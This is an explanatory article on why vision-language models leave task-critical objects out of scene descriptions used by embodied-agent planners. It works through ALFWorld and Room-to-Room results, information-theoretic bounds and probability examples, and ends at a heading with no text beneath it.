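# Why vision-language models leave out the visual details an embodied agent needs

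## How an agent comes to depend on a description of what it sees

An embodied agent is a program that acts in a physical or simulated space through a body with a camera. It might walk down a hallway, open a drawer or carry a mug to the sink. Researchers now often build such agents from general-purpose AI models. In one common design, one model describes the camera image in ordinary prose, and another chooses an action based on that description. The description tends to cover the furniture but leave out the small thing the task is about.

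*PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated home, where the goal is to put a cellphone on an armchair. When prompted to describe the scene in detail, the vision-language model produced a single sentence listing a chair, a table, a frame on the wall "and some objects". This gave the deciding model no indication that a phone was in view. A second prompt stated the goal first, and the new description added a light and a guess that it was daytime but still left out the phone. The deciding model then generated a direct question about whether a cellphone was visible in the same image, and the answer was yes. The revised description places the phone on the chair.

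So the phone was in the picture, and the model could apparently find it once a question named it. Aissi and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their remedy, an agent whose decision-making part routinely asks such questions. The example doesn't show how often a model leaves out something it could find if asked.

### Three ways to build the agent

A language model (LLM) takes text and produces text, while a vision-language model (VLM) can also take images. Most current VLMs contain an LLM. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a connecting part converts them into a form the LLM can use, and the LLM generates text piece by piece. *RxBrain* (2026), a paper on a model for robots, describes several versions of the connecting part, including the small "querying transformer" in the captioning model BLIP-2. In all of these versions, the LLM works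 from the encoder's vectors and never directly from the pixels.

The planner chooses the next action or a sequence of actions. It is often an LLM, but it can also be a classical search program. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a planner that searches over sequences of actions using a formal model of what each action requires and changes. Its plans are always executable in that model. They are guaranteed to be executable in the simulated home only if the model is sound and the agent has matched the objects in its images to the right symbols, so even a planner that makes no mistakes depends on accurate perception.

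The simplest way to combine these parts is a single-model agent, in which one VLM receives the image and the goal and chooses the action itself. *VagueBench* (2026) writes this as z = f(I, o, h), where the plan z depends on the instruction I, the current observation o and the episode history h. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this design by letting fourteen frontier models choose every action from an ordinary camera image. On samples of 100 episodes, the best of them beat the published scores and approached or surpassed the human tester.

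A describe-then-plan system splits the work into two functions:

d = V(p, o)

a = π(g, h, d)

The VLM, V, turns a prompt p and the image o into a description d. The planner, π, then uses the goal g, the history h and d to choose an action a. If p is a fixed instruction such as "Describe the scene in detail", only the planner receives the goal, and the description is goal-blind. If p states the task, the description is goal-aware. In both cases the planner doesn't receive o, so it must rely on d for what the image shows.

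The remaining design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. RT-2, an early example from 2023, outputs robot actions the way a language model outputs text. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any model that generates actions from vision and language and builds on at least one large pretrained model. This definition includes SayCan, in which an LLM chooses among skills the robot already has. The narrower sense is more useful for studying omissions, because a model that goes straight from image to movement need not write a description that a researcher could check for a missing phone.

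The word "standalone" is ambiguous here, because it can mean a VLM that acts alone or one that describes scenes without any input from the planner. The abstract of *PRISM* says "standalone" VLMs overlook task-critical information. Its introduction covers both arrangements, but attributes the missing details to the loose coupling between a describing VLM and its planner. Its lay summary on the conference website likewise says the agent's "eyes" and "brain" operate too independently. If a VLM that acts alone misses the phone, the fault lies somewhere in the model, because its input includes the goal. A VLM under a fixed prompt never receives the goal, so its omission may be a reasonable response to a bad instruction.

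### Two test worlds

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by connecting a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator with 120 rooms to an engine for text adventure games. The agent must do one of six kinds of task: put an object somewhere, examine it under a lamp, clean, heat or cool it before putting it away, or put away two objects of the same kind. It usually has to find the object first, which may mean opening drawers and cabinets.

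The standard test has 134 episodes in rooms the agent did not see in training, with between 17 and 31 episodes for each kind of task. With so few episodes, each one changes the overall score by three quarters of a percentage point and the score on two-object tasks by almost six points. An agent with a true success rate of 75% could easily score from 68% to 82% on a different set of 134 episodes. A gap of two or three points between two agents is therefore weak evidence by itself that one is better.

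In ALFWorld, every 3D scene has a text version. The software builds a text game from a formal description of the scene and fills in templates, so an agent at a table might receive "you see a mug 1, a tomato 1". Researchers can run the same task from images or from text and compare the results. The comparison is slightly unfair to the images, because the text contains information that the images lack. Aissi and colleagues reproduce a bathroom scene in which the text lists a spray bottle, toilet paper, a plunger and a cloth. The image shows only the spray bottle, because the toilet paper is behind it and the plunger and cloth are outside the frame. The text also gives each object the number that the simulator's commands require, as in "take plunger 1".

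Room-to-Room, the other recurring test, measures how well an agent follows directions. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built it from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, with viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart. They paid people to write three sets of directions for each of 7,189 routes, which produced 21,567 instructions averaging 29 words. One of them directs the agent upstairs, past a piano, through an archway and along a hallway to some moose antlers on a wall. The agent moves between neighbouring viewpoints and has to decide for itself when it has arrived. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. In the test buildings, people succeeded 86.4% of the time, the first trained model 20.4%, and an agent that set off in a random direction 13.2%.

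The task-critical details in Room-to-Room are landmarks such as staircases, which are much larger than a phone. Anderson and colleagues also note that most of the homes are "scrupulously clean and tidy", so there is less clutter to obscure objects. If a description of one of these rooms leaves out the staircase, small size does little to explain the omission.

### From object lists to captions

Text has linked sight to planning in ALFWorld from the beginning. Shridhar and colleagues built an agent named BUTLER whose planner learned entirely in the text game. To use it in the 3D rooms, they ran an object detector on each image and put the detector's labels into the game's sentence templates. BUTLER solved 10% of the unseen tasks. Versions that gave the planner image features instead of text solved only 6.0% and 4.5%, which was early evidence in favour of text. BUTLER reached 26% when it had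 perfect object lists from the simulator and could travel instantly between locations, but because it was given both aids together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better perception.

BUTLER's descriptions were crude and could never include an object outside the detector's fixed set of classes. But when the agent went to a place or opened something, everything the detector found there went into the text, without any judgment of what was worth mentioning.

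*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method for connecting pretrained models through language, with no further training. In its robot demonstration, a VLM detected the blocks and bowls on a table, and an LLM given the list in its prompt wrote the steps for a robot arm. The captions generated elsewhere in the paper often lacked details such as the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or the position of one object relative to another.

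The idea of letting the planner ask questions also dates from 2022. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) fed text back to an LLM planner while the robot worked, and distinguished "passive" from "active" scene description. Passive description is given at every step in a set form, whether or not it is useful, while active description is given only when the planner asks a question. In the PRISM example, an active description revealed the cellphone. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, a person answered the planner's questions, so the experiments did not show whether a VLM could answer them.

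Zhou, Hong and Wu (2023), in *NavGPT*, applied free-form captions to Room-to-Room. At each viewpoint, BLIP-2 captioned 24 views, covering eight directions at three heights. GPT-3.5 summarised the three captions for each direction in one sentence, an object detector added the objects it found within 3 metres, and GPT-4 chose where to go. With no training on the task, the system succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the best of the trained systems they compared it with. They attributed the shortfall to information lost in turning images into language and in summarising the walk so far.

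Their smaller experiments, on 216 instructions with GPT-3.5 as the planner, fit that diagnosis. With 60-degree views, the captions described the room generically and the success rate was 10.2%. The rate rose to 16.7% with 45-degree views, but that set-up also included views up and down, so the narrower view may not be the only cause. Adding the detector's list of objects to the captions raised the success rate by about five points, so the list supplied some of the detail the captions had left out.

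One reason researchers have kept using text despite these drawbacks is that training data is scarce. *LangNav* (2023) used captions and detected objects as the only perceptual input to a trained language model, and did better than agents working from visual features when there were only 10 to 100 expert demonstrations to learn from. *P3Nav* (2026), by contrast, argues that modular designs lose information and let errors build up from one module to the next, so it trains perception, prediction and planning as one network.

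Another reason to use a description is that people can read it. *VIPER* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) used free-form captions in ALFWorld, pairing a frozen VLM that described the scene with a trained LLM planner. The VLM received the same prompt at every step, and the prompt didn't mention the goal. VIPER solved 75% of the unseen episodes. In one failure, the task called for an egg, but the description included an apple and no egg, and the agent went for the apple. Aissi and colleagues could trace the mistake to perception by reading the description. A single-model agent they trained for comparison did about as well, but all they could extract from it was a noisy map of which pixels had mattered.

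BUTLER used text to link perception and reasoning in ALFWorld five years before VIPER, so the VIPER paper's claim that its agent was the first to do this in tasks of this kind can't be right as worded. VIPER's real novelty in ALFWorld was to replace the detector's list with a general VLM's prose, and to train the planner on that prose without help from the text twin. This also made the planner depend on captions, which include only some of what an image shows.

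### Five points at which a detail can drop out

Information about a phone on a chair can be lost at any of five points before an agent picks the phone up. A failed episode may look much the same from outside whichever point is responsible, but each needs a different remedy.

1. The detail is not in the image. The plunger in the bathroom scene is an example. No better description would help, and the agent has to move, turn its camera or open something.

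2. The detail is in the image, but the encoder's vectors do not preserve it. A pen that covers a few pixels may leave no usable trace. No change of prompt can bring it back, though a closer view might.

3. The vectors preserve the detail, but the description does not mention it. This is an omission in the strict sense, and the cellphone looks like a case of it. The usual sign is a correct answer to a direct question about the same image.

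4. The description gets the detail wrong. In another example from *PRISM*, the goal was to put a CD on a dining table, and the goal-aware description duly placed a CD on the table. A direct question got the answer that there were none. Inventions of this sort go by the name of hallucinations. Direct questions are not immune either. The same paper twice prints one question about a downward staircase, both times beside the same description of a hall with a chandelier, and the answer is yes in one place and no in the other. A bare yes about a cellphone is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it helps that the phone also came with a location.

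5. The description contains the detail, but the planner fails to use it. Aissi and colleagues tested two planners in VIPER with the same VLM writing the descriptions. Success was 72% with a planner of 7 billion parameters and 57% with one of 1 billion, and the fault for those 15 points can hardly lie with the VLM. Length may do some of the damage as well. When the designers of PRISM simply appended questions and answers to the descriptions in a Room-to-Room example, the planner's prompt grew to 1,764 tokens (word fragments), against 967 for a merged version, and they suspect that the padding buries the facts that matter.

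## What theory says about a description written without the goal

When a VLM leaves the phone out of its description, a planner that reads only text has to choose an action without knowing about the phone. If we state the problem exactly, we can work out with basic probability how much worse the planner's choice can be.

Aissi and colleagues model the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice by an agent that can't see everything. The image o, description d, goal g, history h and action a are the same as before. What the model adds is a state s of the world, which includes the contents of closed drawers. Many different states can produce the same image. Let a* be the right action, the one an agent would take if it knew s and wanted g. With a fixed prompt, the information flows in one direction:

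s → o → d → a

The goal and the history enter only at the last arrow.

### An upper limit on the description

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X, measured in bits. By the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write this as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. Here the VLM is the function and the image is its input, so

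I(a*; d | g, h) ≤ I(a*; o | g, h)

The description d can carry no more information about the right action than the image does. This remains true if the VLM picks its words partly at random, because the randomness doesn't depend on where the phone is. The planner reasons from d, so thinking for longer can't recover the phone's location if the description omits it. The planner can fall back on general knowledge, such as that phones often lie on desks, but it already had that knowledge without the image.

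The inequality applies to goal-aware descriptions too, so it doesn't by itself show that goal-blind ones are worse. A goal-aware description has the same upper limit because, once the goal is fixed, it is also computed from the image. A goal-blind description could reach that limit by listing everything in view. The problem arises when the description must be short and the goal is unknown.

The planner may still do better with the description than with the image. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Their measure of usable information depends on what the reader can compute, and processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from data, which create no new information but can make the existing information easier to use.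 A text-only planner can't use pixels at all, so even a poor description helps it a lot. This may be part of why BUTLER did better with crude text than with image features.

The limit also assumes that the planner gets information about the image only from the description. *MIRL* (2026) applies the inequality to a single VLM that first describes an image and then reasons its way to an answer, but only "by analogy". The caution is justified because such a model normally still has the image as input while it reasons, so it can use details it never wrote down.

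### Different scenes, same words

Suppose two images lead to the same description. With the same goal and history, the planner then receives identical input, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both scenes. If the scenes require different actions, its chances of being right in each add up to at most 100%. When the scenes are equally common, even the best planner can't be right more than half the time.

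*RAVEN* (2026), a paper on memory for navigating robots, gives the example of a captioner that might reduce a picture of chicken thighs to "meat in a refrigerator". A later search of the stored captions for chicken thighs can miss the picture, because the caption doesn't distinguish chicken from beef. The captioner can't be told the goal in this case, since nobody knows the query when the robot takes the picture.

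Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named this confusion perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. Their simulated robot moved coloured blocks and had two "markers", each of which pointed at one object and registered a few of its features. The robot's entire sensory input was 20 bits. If both markers pointed at a blue block, two different arrangements of blocks could produce the same 20 bits. The same arrangement could also produce different bits when a marker moved.

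Some aliasing is harmless, but *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* uses the term only for situations that look the same and require different responses. Its example is a robot that can only see forward and has to decide whether to back up, which depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. The robot's camera causes the aliasing in that example, whereas in the phone example the description causes it by not mentioning the phone.

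Scenes that share a representation can cause trouble even if they need the same action. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of eight places with a reward at the right-hand end, where stepping right is always correct. The agent can't tell the third place from the sixth, so when it learns the value of each place by trial and error, it gives both the same value, between their two true ones. That value is too high for the third place, which makes stepping back from the fourth look better than going on, so an agent that starts with the correct policy learns to abandon it.

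This matters for agents whose planners learn from reward while reading descriptions. Aissi and colleagues train their planner partly this way, and estimate the value of a situation from the description, the goal and the history. The history should help, because an agent that remembers passing the third place can recognise the sixth. Experiments are needed to show whether any of the damage remains.

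### Enough for one goal but not for all

A description leaves out most of what is in a picture, usually without harm. The theory of state abstraction is about what an agent can safely leave out. An abstraction is a function that gives each state a coarser label, and a description can serve as such a label. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the known kinds of abstraction into one framework. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, restates the main results and ranks five kinds by what each preserves. The most detailed kind keeps everything needed to predict the next state and reward, while the coarsest merges any states that have the same best action.

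The coarsest kind of description isn't always enough. In a small example grid world, a state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The horizontal coordinate alone determines the best action, but a planner that has to work out a plan from this coordinate alone can settle on a worse action. Adding the vertical coordinate also preserves the value of the best action, and planning then gives the right result. An agent that has already learned what to do can therefore use a less detailed description than one that has to work out a plan.

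All of these results hold for one task at a time, with its own rewards. A description written without the goal has to serve whatever task comes along. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) works out what this requires. It studies the internal representations of neural networks, but its definitions apply equally well to prose. Two inputs are equivalent for a family of tasks if every task in the family has the same answer for both. Grouping equivalent inputs together gives the coarsest representation that is sufficient for the whole family. Adding a task to the family can split a group but can never merge two of them. If a representation merges two inputs that have different answers on some task, no reader of that representation can answer correctly for both.

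The description in the first PRISM example listed a chair, a table, a frame on the wall and some objects. It is sufficient for the goal of walking to the chair, but not for a goal that involves the cellphone, because a room with the phone and a room without it could both produce the same description.

The number of cases a description must distinguish grows quickly with the number of possible targets. Suppose each of 20 small objects may or may not be in view, and any of them could be the target. A description that has to serve every goal must distinguish 2^20 possible rooms, a little over a million. If the goal names the phone, the description only has to distinguish two cases, whether the phone is in view or not. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests whether captions can serve many goals by having a text-only LLM answer multiple-choice questions from a caption alone, with an average of about 50 questions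 per image. One of its four domains consists of scenes for embodied agents.

Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, provide a way to measure the shortfall. They were studying how one part of a reinforcement learning system passes subgoals to another, but their formula carries over to descriptions. Compare the best policy that can see the image with a planner that reads only d. The average gap between their action probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of two terms:

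gap = (planner's error given d) + I(a*; o | g, h, d)

Training the planner can reduce its error but not the second term, which is the information about the right action that the image contains and the description lacks. A description is sufficient for a goal, at a given point in an episode, when this second term is zero.

Some loss in performance is tolerable. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) shows that the loss stays bounded when an abstraction merges situations that are similar but not identical. Merging two rooms that differ only by a centimetre in the position of a mug barely affects performance, but the agent can fail its task if the abstraction merges a room that has the phone on the chair with one that has it somewhere else.

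### A worked example

Suppose a phone is equally likely to be on the chair or somewhere else, and the agent has one chance to go to the right place. The description mentions the phone 30% of the time when it is on the chair, and never mentions a phone on the chair when there isn't one. These numbers are illustrative.

In 15% of all cases, the description mentions the phone, and the planner correctly goes to the chair. In the other 85%, the description doesn't mention the phone. That 85% is made up of 35% where the phone is on the chair and 50% where it is elsewhere, so the planner's best guess is "elsewhere". The planner is therefore right 15% + 50% = 65% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no description.

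Suppose the planner queries whether there is a phone on the chair whenever the description doesn't mention one, and the answer is correct 90% of the time, whether or not the phone is there.

| Phone | Mentioned? | Answer | Share of cases | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the chair | Yes | Not asked | 15% | Right |
| On the chair | No | Yes | 31.5% | Right |
| On the chair | No | No | 3.5% | Wrong |
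| Elsewhere | No | No | 45% | Right |
| Elsewhere | No | Yes | 5% | Wrong |

The planner is now right 91.5% of the time. If the image fully determines the right action, it carries one bit of information about that action. The description alone carries about 0.17 of a bit, and the description and answer together carry about 0.61. This increase is consistent with the data processing inequality because the answer comes from a second look at the image, not from the description.

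If a task needs three independent choices of this kind, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.65³, or about 27%, without questions and 0.915³, or about 77%, with them. Real choices are rarely independent. A VLM that misses a phone in one frame may well miss it in the next. An agent that goes to the wrong place can also often come back. Measuring the combined effect of missed objects in practice requires tests in which researchers damage or replace an agent's perception.

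A question also helps less when the description is already good. After a description that doesn't mention the phone, guessing "elsewhere" is right 59% of the time (50 of 85 cases), so an answer has to be more accurate than that to help. If the description mentioned the phone nine times in ten, the planner would be right 95% of the time without asking, and an answer with 90% accuracy would add nothing.

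The example also shows how a planner can misread an omission. Suppose the phone is on the chair 70% of the time and everything else is as before. When the description doesn't mention the phone, the chair is still the better guess, by 49 cases to 30. A planner that ignores the description and always goes to the chair is right 70% of the time, while one that takes every omission to mean the phone is absent is right only 51% of the time.

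Whitehead and Ballard gave their robot eight overt actions, which change the world, and six perceptual actions, which only change what the agent senses. In their terms, asking a VLM about the chair is a perceptual action. They also saw that an agent has to represent what matters for a task in order to learn it, but has to know something about how to do the task in order to learn what matters. An LLM planner avoids part of this problem because it starts with some knowledge of the task, such as that a task about a phone requires finding one.

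A system that collects facts by asking questions about an image needs a way to decide when to stop. *Thinking with Patterns* (Jian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a checker that tests at each step whether the facts collected so far are enough to plan for one particular goal. If they aren't, the system inspects more of the image, but only the parts that could affect the plan. In the paper's shortest-path puzzles, the facts are enough once the planner has a path that would be the shortest no matter what the remaining squares contain.

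### Writing more, or stating the goal

A VLM that listed everything it could see would mention the phone more often and reduce the need for questions, but the planner would then have to find the phone in a long list. Whitehead and Ballard objected to complete representations for "clogging the system with irrelevant detail" and for requiring the sensors to keep every detail accurate.

In the phone example, suppose the planner sometimes overlooks a phone that the description mentions, and then guesses "elsewhere". To match the 91.5% accuracy from asking, the description must mention the phone, and the planner must notice the mention, in 83% of the cases where the phone is on the chair. If the description mentions the phone 90% of the time and the planner notices the mention 80% of the time, both happen in 72% of those cases, and overall accuracy is 86%. This is far better than 65%, so a longer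 description can be worthwhile, but a short description plus a question is still more accurate.

The other response is to tell the VLM the goal. In principle, this can't make the best possible description worse, because the VLM could ignore the goal and write what it would have written without it. Xu and colleagues' theory needs a similar assumption, which they call "optional ignorance", that the reader is free to disregard any extra information. But a real VLM may not be able to disregard the goal. If the prompt mentions a phone, the model may report one that isn't there because a phone would be plausible.

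Let m be the chance that the description mentions a phone on the chair when it is there, and f the chance that it does so when the phone is elsewhere. As long as m is at least as large as f, the best planner is right with probability

(1 + m − f) / 2

With m = 0.3 and f = 0, this gives the 65% from before. If stating the goal raised m to 0.7 and f to 0.5, the VLM would find the phone more than twice as often, but the planner would be right only 60% of the time. Stating the goal helps only if it adds more true mentions than false ones. In ALFWorld, Aissi and colleagues measured a net loss in success.

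Direct questions also name the phone, so they carry some of the same risk. The 91.5% figure assumed that the VLM's answers are equally reliable whether or not the phone is on the chair. If the VLM was biased towards answering yes, and was right 98% of the time when the phone was there but only 70% when it wasn't, the planner's accuracy would drop to about 84%. A question still has an advantage over a goal-aware description because the planner also has the first description, which was written before anyone mentioned a phone.

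### Seeing and saying

The inequality doesn't show how often current models leave out something important, or that descriptions written without the goal must lose a lot. The 30% in the example could as easily have been 95%, leaving little to fix. One measurement suggests that the loss can be small. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) had four VLMs answer benchmark questions from the image, and then from a description they had written before seeing the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. But those benchmarks may ask mostly about things that any description would include, and a phone in a cluttered room could be a harder case.

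The theory also doesn't show where the information is lost. The planner in the example is right 65% of the time whether the encoder's vectors contain no information about the phone or the VLM doesn't mention it, but asking the VLM a question helps only in the second case. *Position* (2025) argues that some of the loss happens before the VLM writes anything. It derives a bound on what reasoning can recover once a model has projected its visual features into a space aligned with text, and maintains that the projection loses some fine spatial detail. Such a bound would also apply to single-model agents, since they reason from the same vectors.

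The small drops in *Perception or Reasoning?* don't rule this out. The same VLM answered both times, so if its encoder had missed a phone, both scores would have been lower, with no gap between them.

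## Comparisons of the same tasks in text and in images

Researchers can use ALFWorld's paired text and image versions to measure how much a real agent loses by relying on what a VLM notices, which can't be calculated from probability theory. They can give one agent the simulator's own correct text, give another only camera images, and compare how often each succeeds at the same tasks. If nothing else differs between the two, the gap in their success rates is the loss caused by having to work from images.

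The agents in the published comparisons differ in much more than whether they receive text or images. Aissi and colleagues compiled the figures usually cited for the VIPER paper in 2025 and repeated most of them in the PRISM paper. Three of the agents read the simulator's text. ReAct prompts an LLM to alternate between reasoning and acting, AutoGen has several LLMs cooperate, and Reflexion has an LLM write notes on its failures and try again. EMMA acts on images but learned from an LLM that read the text version of the tasks. RL4VLM is a VLM trained by trial and error.

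| Agent | Input during the test, as compiled | Year of result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Simulator text | 2023 | 91% |
| AutoGen | Simulator text | 2023 | 77% |
| ReAct | Simulator text | 2023 | 54% |
| EMMA | Images, after training with text | 2023 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP | Images | 2023 | 22% |
| RL4VLM | Images | 2024 | 21% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Images | 2023 | 16% |
| Idefics-2 | Images | 2025 | 2% |
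| Florence-2 | Images | 2025 | 1% |

These results come from models far weaker than those of late 2026. The fourteen frontier models that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested this year did much better when given ordinary camera images. The table is still worth examining because papers keep citing it as evidence that VLMs overlook what matters.

We should be cautious in comparing text with images, because the three text agents' scores range from 54% to 91% even though all three had correct descriptions. That 37-point spread has to come from how they reason and how many attempts they get. Reflexion's score follows repeated tries at a task, so comparing it with an image agent's first try exaggerates the advantage of text.

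### Facts no camera could supply

In the bathroom scene described earlier, the image shows the spray bottle but not the other three objects in the simulator's text. A VLM that described this image perfectly would have a recall of 25% measured against the text. If the task calls for the plunger, the text agent can pick it up at once, but the image agent has no evidence that it is there. Aissi and colleagues use the scene to explain why they treat text agents as a separate class with privileged information. The gap between the classes therefore reflects both details that a VLM missed and facts that were never in the image.

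The object numbers in the text are another advantage. One desk in the VIPER paper holds "pencil 2" and "pencil 3", which helps an agent that has to put away two pencils keep track of which one it has moved. Aissi and colleagues suggest that such identifiers explain why Reflexion (88%) and EMMA (67%) beat VIPER (53%) on two-object tasks. The identifiers can't be the whole explanation, because ReAct and AutoGen also had them and scored only 35% and 41%, and EMMA received only images when it was tested.

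Hidden objects inflate the gap between text and images, but ALFWorld could also understate the harm of an omission for agents that choose from a list of possible commands. The simulator supplies such a list for each scene, and for the bathroom it includes taking the toilet paper, the plunger and the cloth. An agent that chooses from this list may pick up a plunger that the image didn't show and the description didn't mention. VIPER chooses only among possible actions, and its recorded choices include commands such as "take egg 1 from garbagecan 1", with a number that its captions don't contain.

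Some of the gap between text and images appears even without a VLM. ALFWorld comes with an expert program that follows hand-written rules, with one version for text and another for the 3D rooms. According to Aissi and colleagues, the text version does better.

### The same encoder, 60 points apart

*Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced EMMA and is the source of many of the figures in the table. During training, EMMA acts on images while software converts the simulator's record of each scene into text. An LLM reads the text and picks an action, and EMMA learns to prefer that action to its own. The LLM also reviews EMMA's past attempts and keeps notes, which improve its later advice. At test time, EMMA receives only the images and the task.

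EMMA takes its image encoder, querying transformer and LLM from InstructBLIP. Yang and colleagues kept all three frozen and trained only the layer that passes visual features to the LLM. InstructBLIP scored 22% after learning to copy 170,000 demonstrations by the rule-based expert, while EMMA scored 82%. Since both use the same pretrained encoder, its vectors must have preserved enough visual detail for most of these tasks. InstructBLIP's failures are therefore better evidence of what the rest of the system had learned to do with those vectors than of what the encoder could pick up.

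The VIPER paper describes MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP as untrained, and the PRISM paper also describes MiniGPT-4 that way, but Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on demonstrations. Idefics-2 and Florence-2 are therefore the only VLMs in the table that had no training in ALFWorld, and they scored 2% and 1%. Scores this low mainly reflect unfamiliarity with the game. After training on demonstrations from images alone, Idefics-2 reached 69% in the experiments by Aissi and colleagues, higher than ReAct's score with perfect text. Training may have improved its vision somewhat, but it also taught the model the commands and the usual order of steps.

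The wording of instructions also affects performance. When Yang and colleagues replaced the standard task instructions with ones written by people, keeping the tasks the same, InstructBLIP fell from 22% to 1% and EMMA from 82% to 68%. Text agents also did worse, with ReAct falling from 54% to 37%. These losses come from understanding the instruction or connecting it to the scene, since new wording doesn't make objects harder to see.

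Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work that reports a human success rate of 91% from images. The humans may not have worked under the same conditions as the agents, but the figure suggests that the hidden objects rarely make a task impossible, since someone who can't see the plunger from one position can move and look again.

### Images with a correct list added

If overlooked objects were the main problem, giving a VLM a correct list of them should help a lot. RL4VLM is in effect a test of this, although the later papers classify it as an image-only agent.

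Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to reason in words and then name an action. Their ALFWorld prompt included the simulator's text description of the scene and every command allowed at that moment. In their printed example, the model receives an image of a kitchen, a list of what is on the cabinet, including a pan, a kettle and four stove knobs, and commands for taking each object. The model could therefore read the objects' names in the text without finding the objects in the image.

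RL4VLM still succeeded only 21.7% of the time. In March 2024, Zhai and colleagues gave the same prompt to two leading commercial models, GPT-4V and Gemini, which scored 19.4% and 13.5%. All three models had the list, so missing objects can't explain most of their failures. Aissi and colleagues propose two other causes: the prompt contains no record of past actions, and the model writes its action freely instead of choosing from the allowed ones. The first would be a serious handicap in a task that involves searching one cabinet after another. The 21.7% is only loosely comparable with the rest of the table because it is the peak of a training curve averaged over 200 episodes.

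*RoboAgent*, discussed below, repeats the error by including the same GPT-4V, Gemini and RL4VLM figures in a table of results from visual observation. These figures are not success rates for VLMs working from pictures alone.

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) broke household planning into separate skills and evaluated 18 LLMs on them in two simulators. These included goal interpretation, which means turning an instruction into formal conditions, such as that the fridge must not be stained, and action sequencing, which means producing the steps from the starting state to the goal. In a side experiment, they gave the VLM LLaVA a scene graph, a list of the objects present and the relations between them.

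| Model | Goal interpretation | Action sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA without a scene graph | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA with a scene graph | 25.8 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3, text only | 31.5 | 11.1 |

The scene graph nearly tripled the first score and more than quadrupled the second. On action sequencing, it raised LLaVA to Llama 3's level, so almost all of the VLM's disadvantage against the text model came from difficulty extracting facts from the image. Both models still scored close to 11 out of 100, so most of the planning problem remained even when the facts were supplied.

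Even these gains may not all be due to better perception. A formal goal has to use the simulator's names for objects and states, and a scene graph supplies them, much as ALFWorld's text supplies "plunger 1". The LLMs in the main experiments also received the state as symbols, but they made many plans that couldn't be carried out. Li and colleagues put such errors at 45.2%, with missing steps accounting for 19.5%. A typical mistake was trying to fetch something from a closed container without opening it.

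### One model in both versions

A better comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only its input. Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) come close to this in *RoboAgent*. Their agent uses one 3-billion-parameter VLM in several roles. A scheduler decides what to do next and calls on five skills: suggesting where to look, checking whether an object is in view, describing an object's state, turning an instruction into commands, and summarising what the last actions achieved. After training the model on images, they switched the skills that depend on images to ALFWorld's text, with no further training.

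In unfamiliar rooms, the agent succeeded 77.6% of the time from images and 94.0% from text. The image scores for each kind of task are consistent with 104 successes in the standard 134 episodes, and the text score is consistent with 126. The gap of 22 episodes is about four times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This comparison is much better evidence than the contrast between Reflexion and Florence-2, because the same trained weights produced both of the agent's scores.

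The 16-point gap still reflects more than missed details. ALFWorld's text lists objects outside the frame and reports whether the agent's last action worked, which an agent given images has to judge from what it sees. Both differences widen the gap. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues never trained the agent on text observations, so its text score might have been even higher with that training.

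The same paper shows how much an image score can change when the images stay the same. The model scored 44.8% after training on expert demonstrations alone. When Xu and colleagues then trained it on corrected versions of its own attempts, the score rose to 73.1%, and further training of the scheduler raised it to 77.6%. The corrections covered both perception and action, so these results don't show how much of the rise came from better perception. But if the text score had stayed the same, a text-image gap measured after the first stage would have been roughly three times as large.

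Xu and colleagues quote results for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024. In unfamiliar rooms, it scored 24.0% from images and 83.6% from text, a gap of almost 60 points. Both numbers come from other papers, and the prompts may have differed in more than the type of observation. Xu and colleagues also quote 56.3% for GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark that uses images from the same simulator and tasks from the same household dataset, but different commands and instructions. If GPT-4o simply couldn't see what mattered in these rooms, it should have done badly on both image-based tests.

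RoboAgent does worse on EB-ALFRED (67.0%) than on ALFWorld, so EB-ALFRED isn't simply an easier test. Xu and colleagues point out that agents in ALFWorld can travel only to furniture and containers, which makes the search for an object long. A model not trained for that search can fail even if it recognises everything it comes across.

### When the text is wrong

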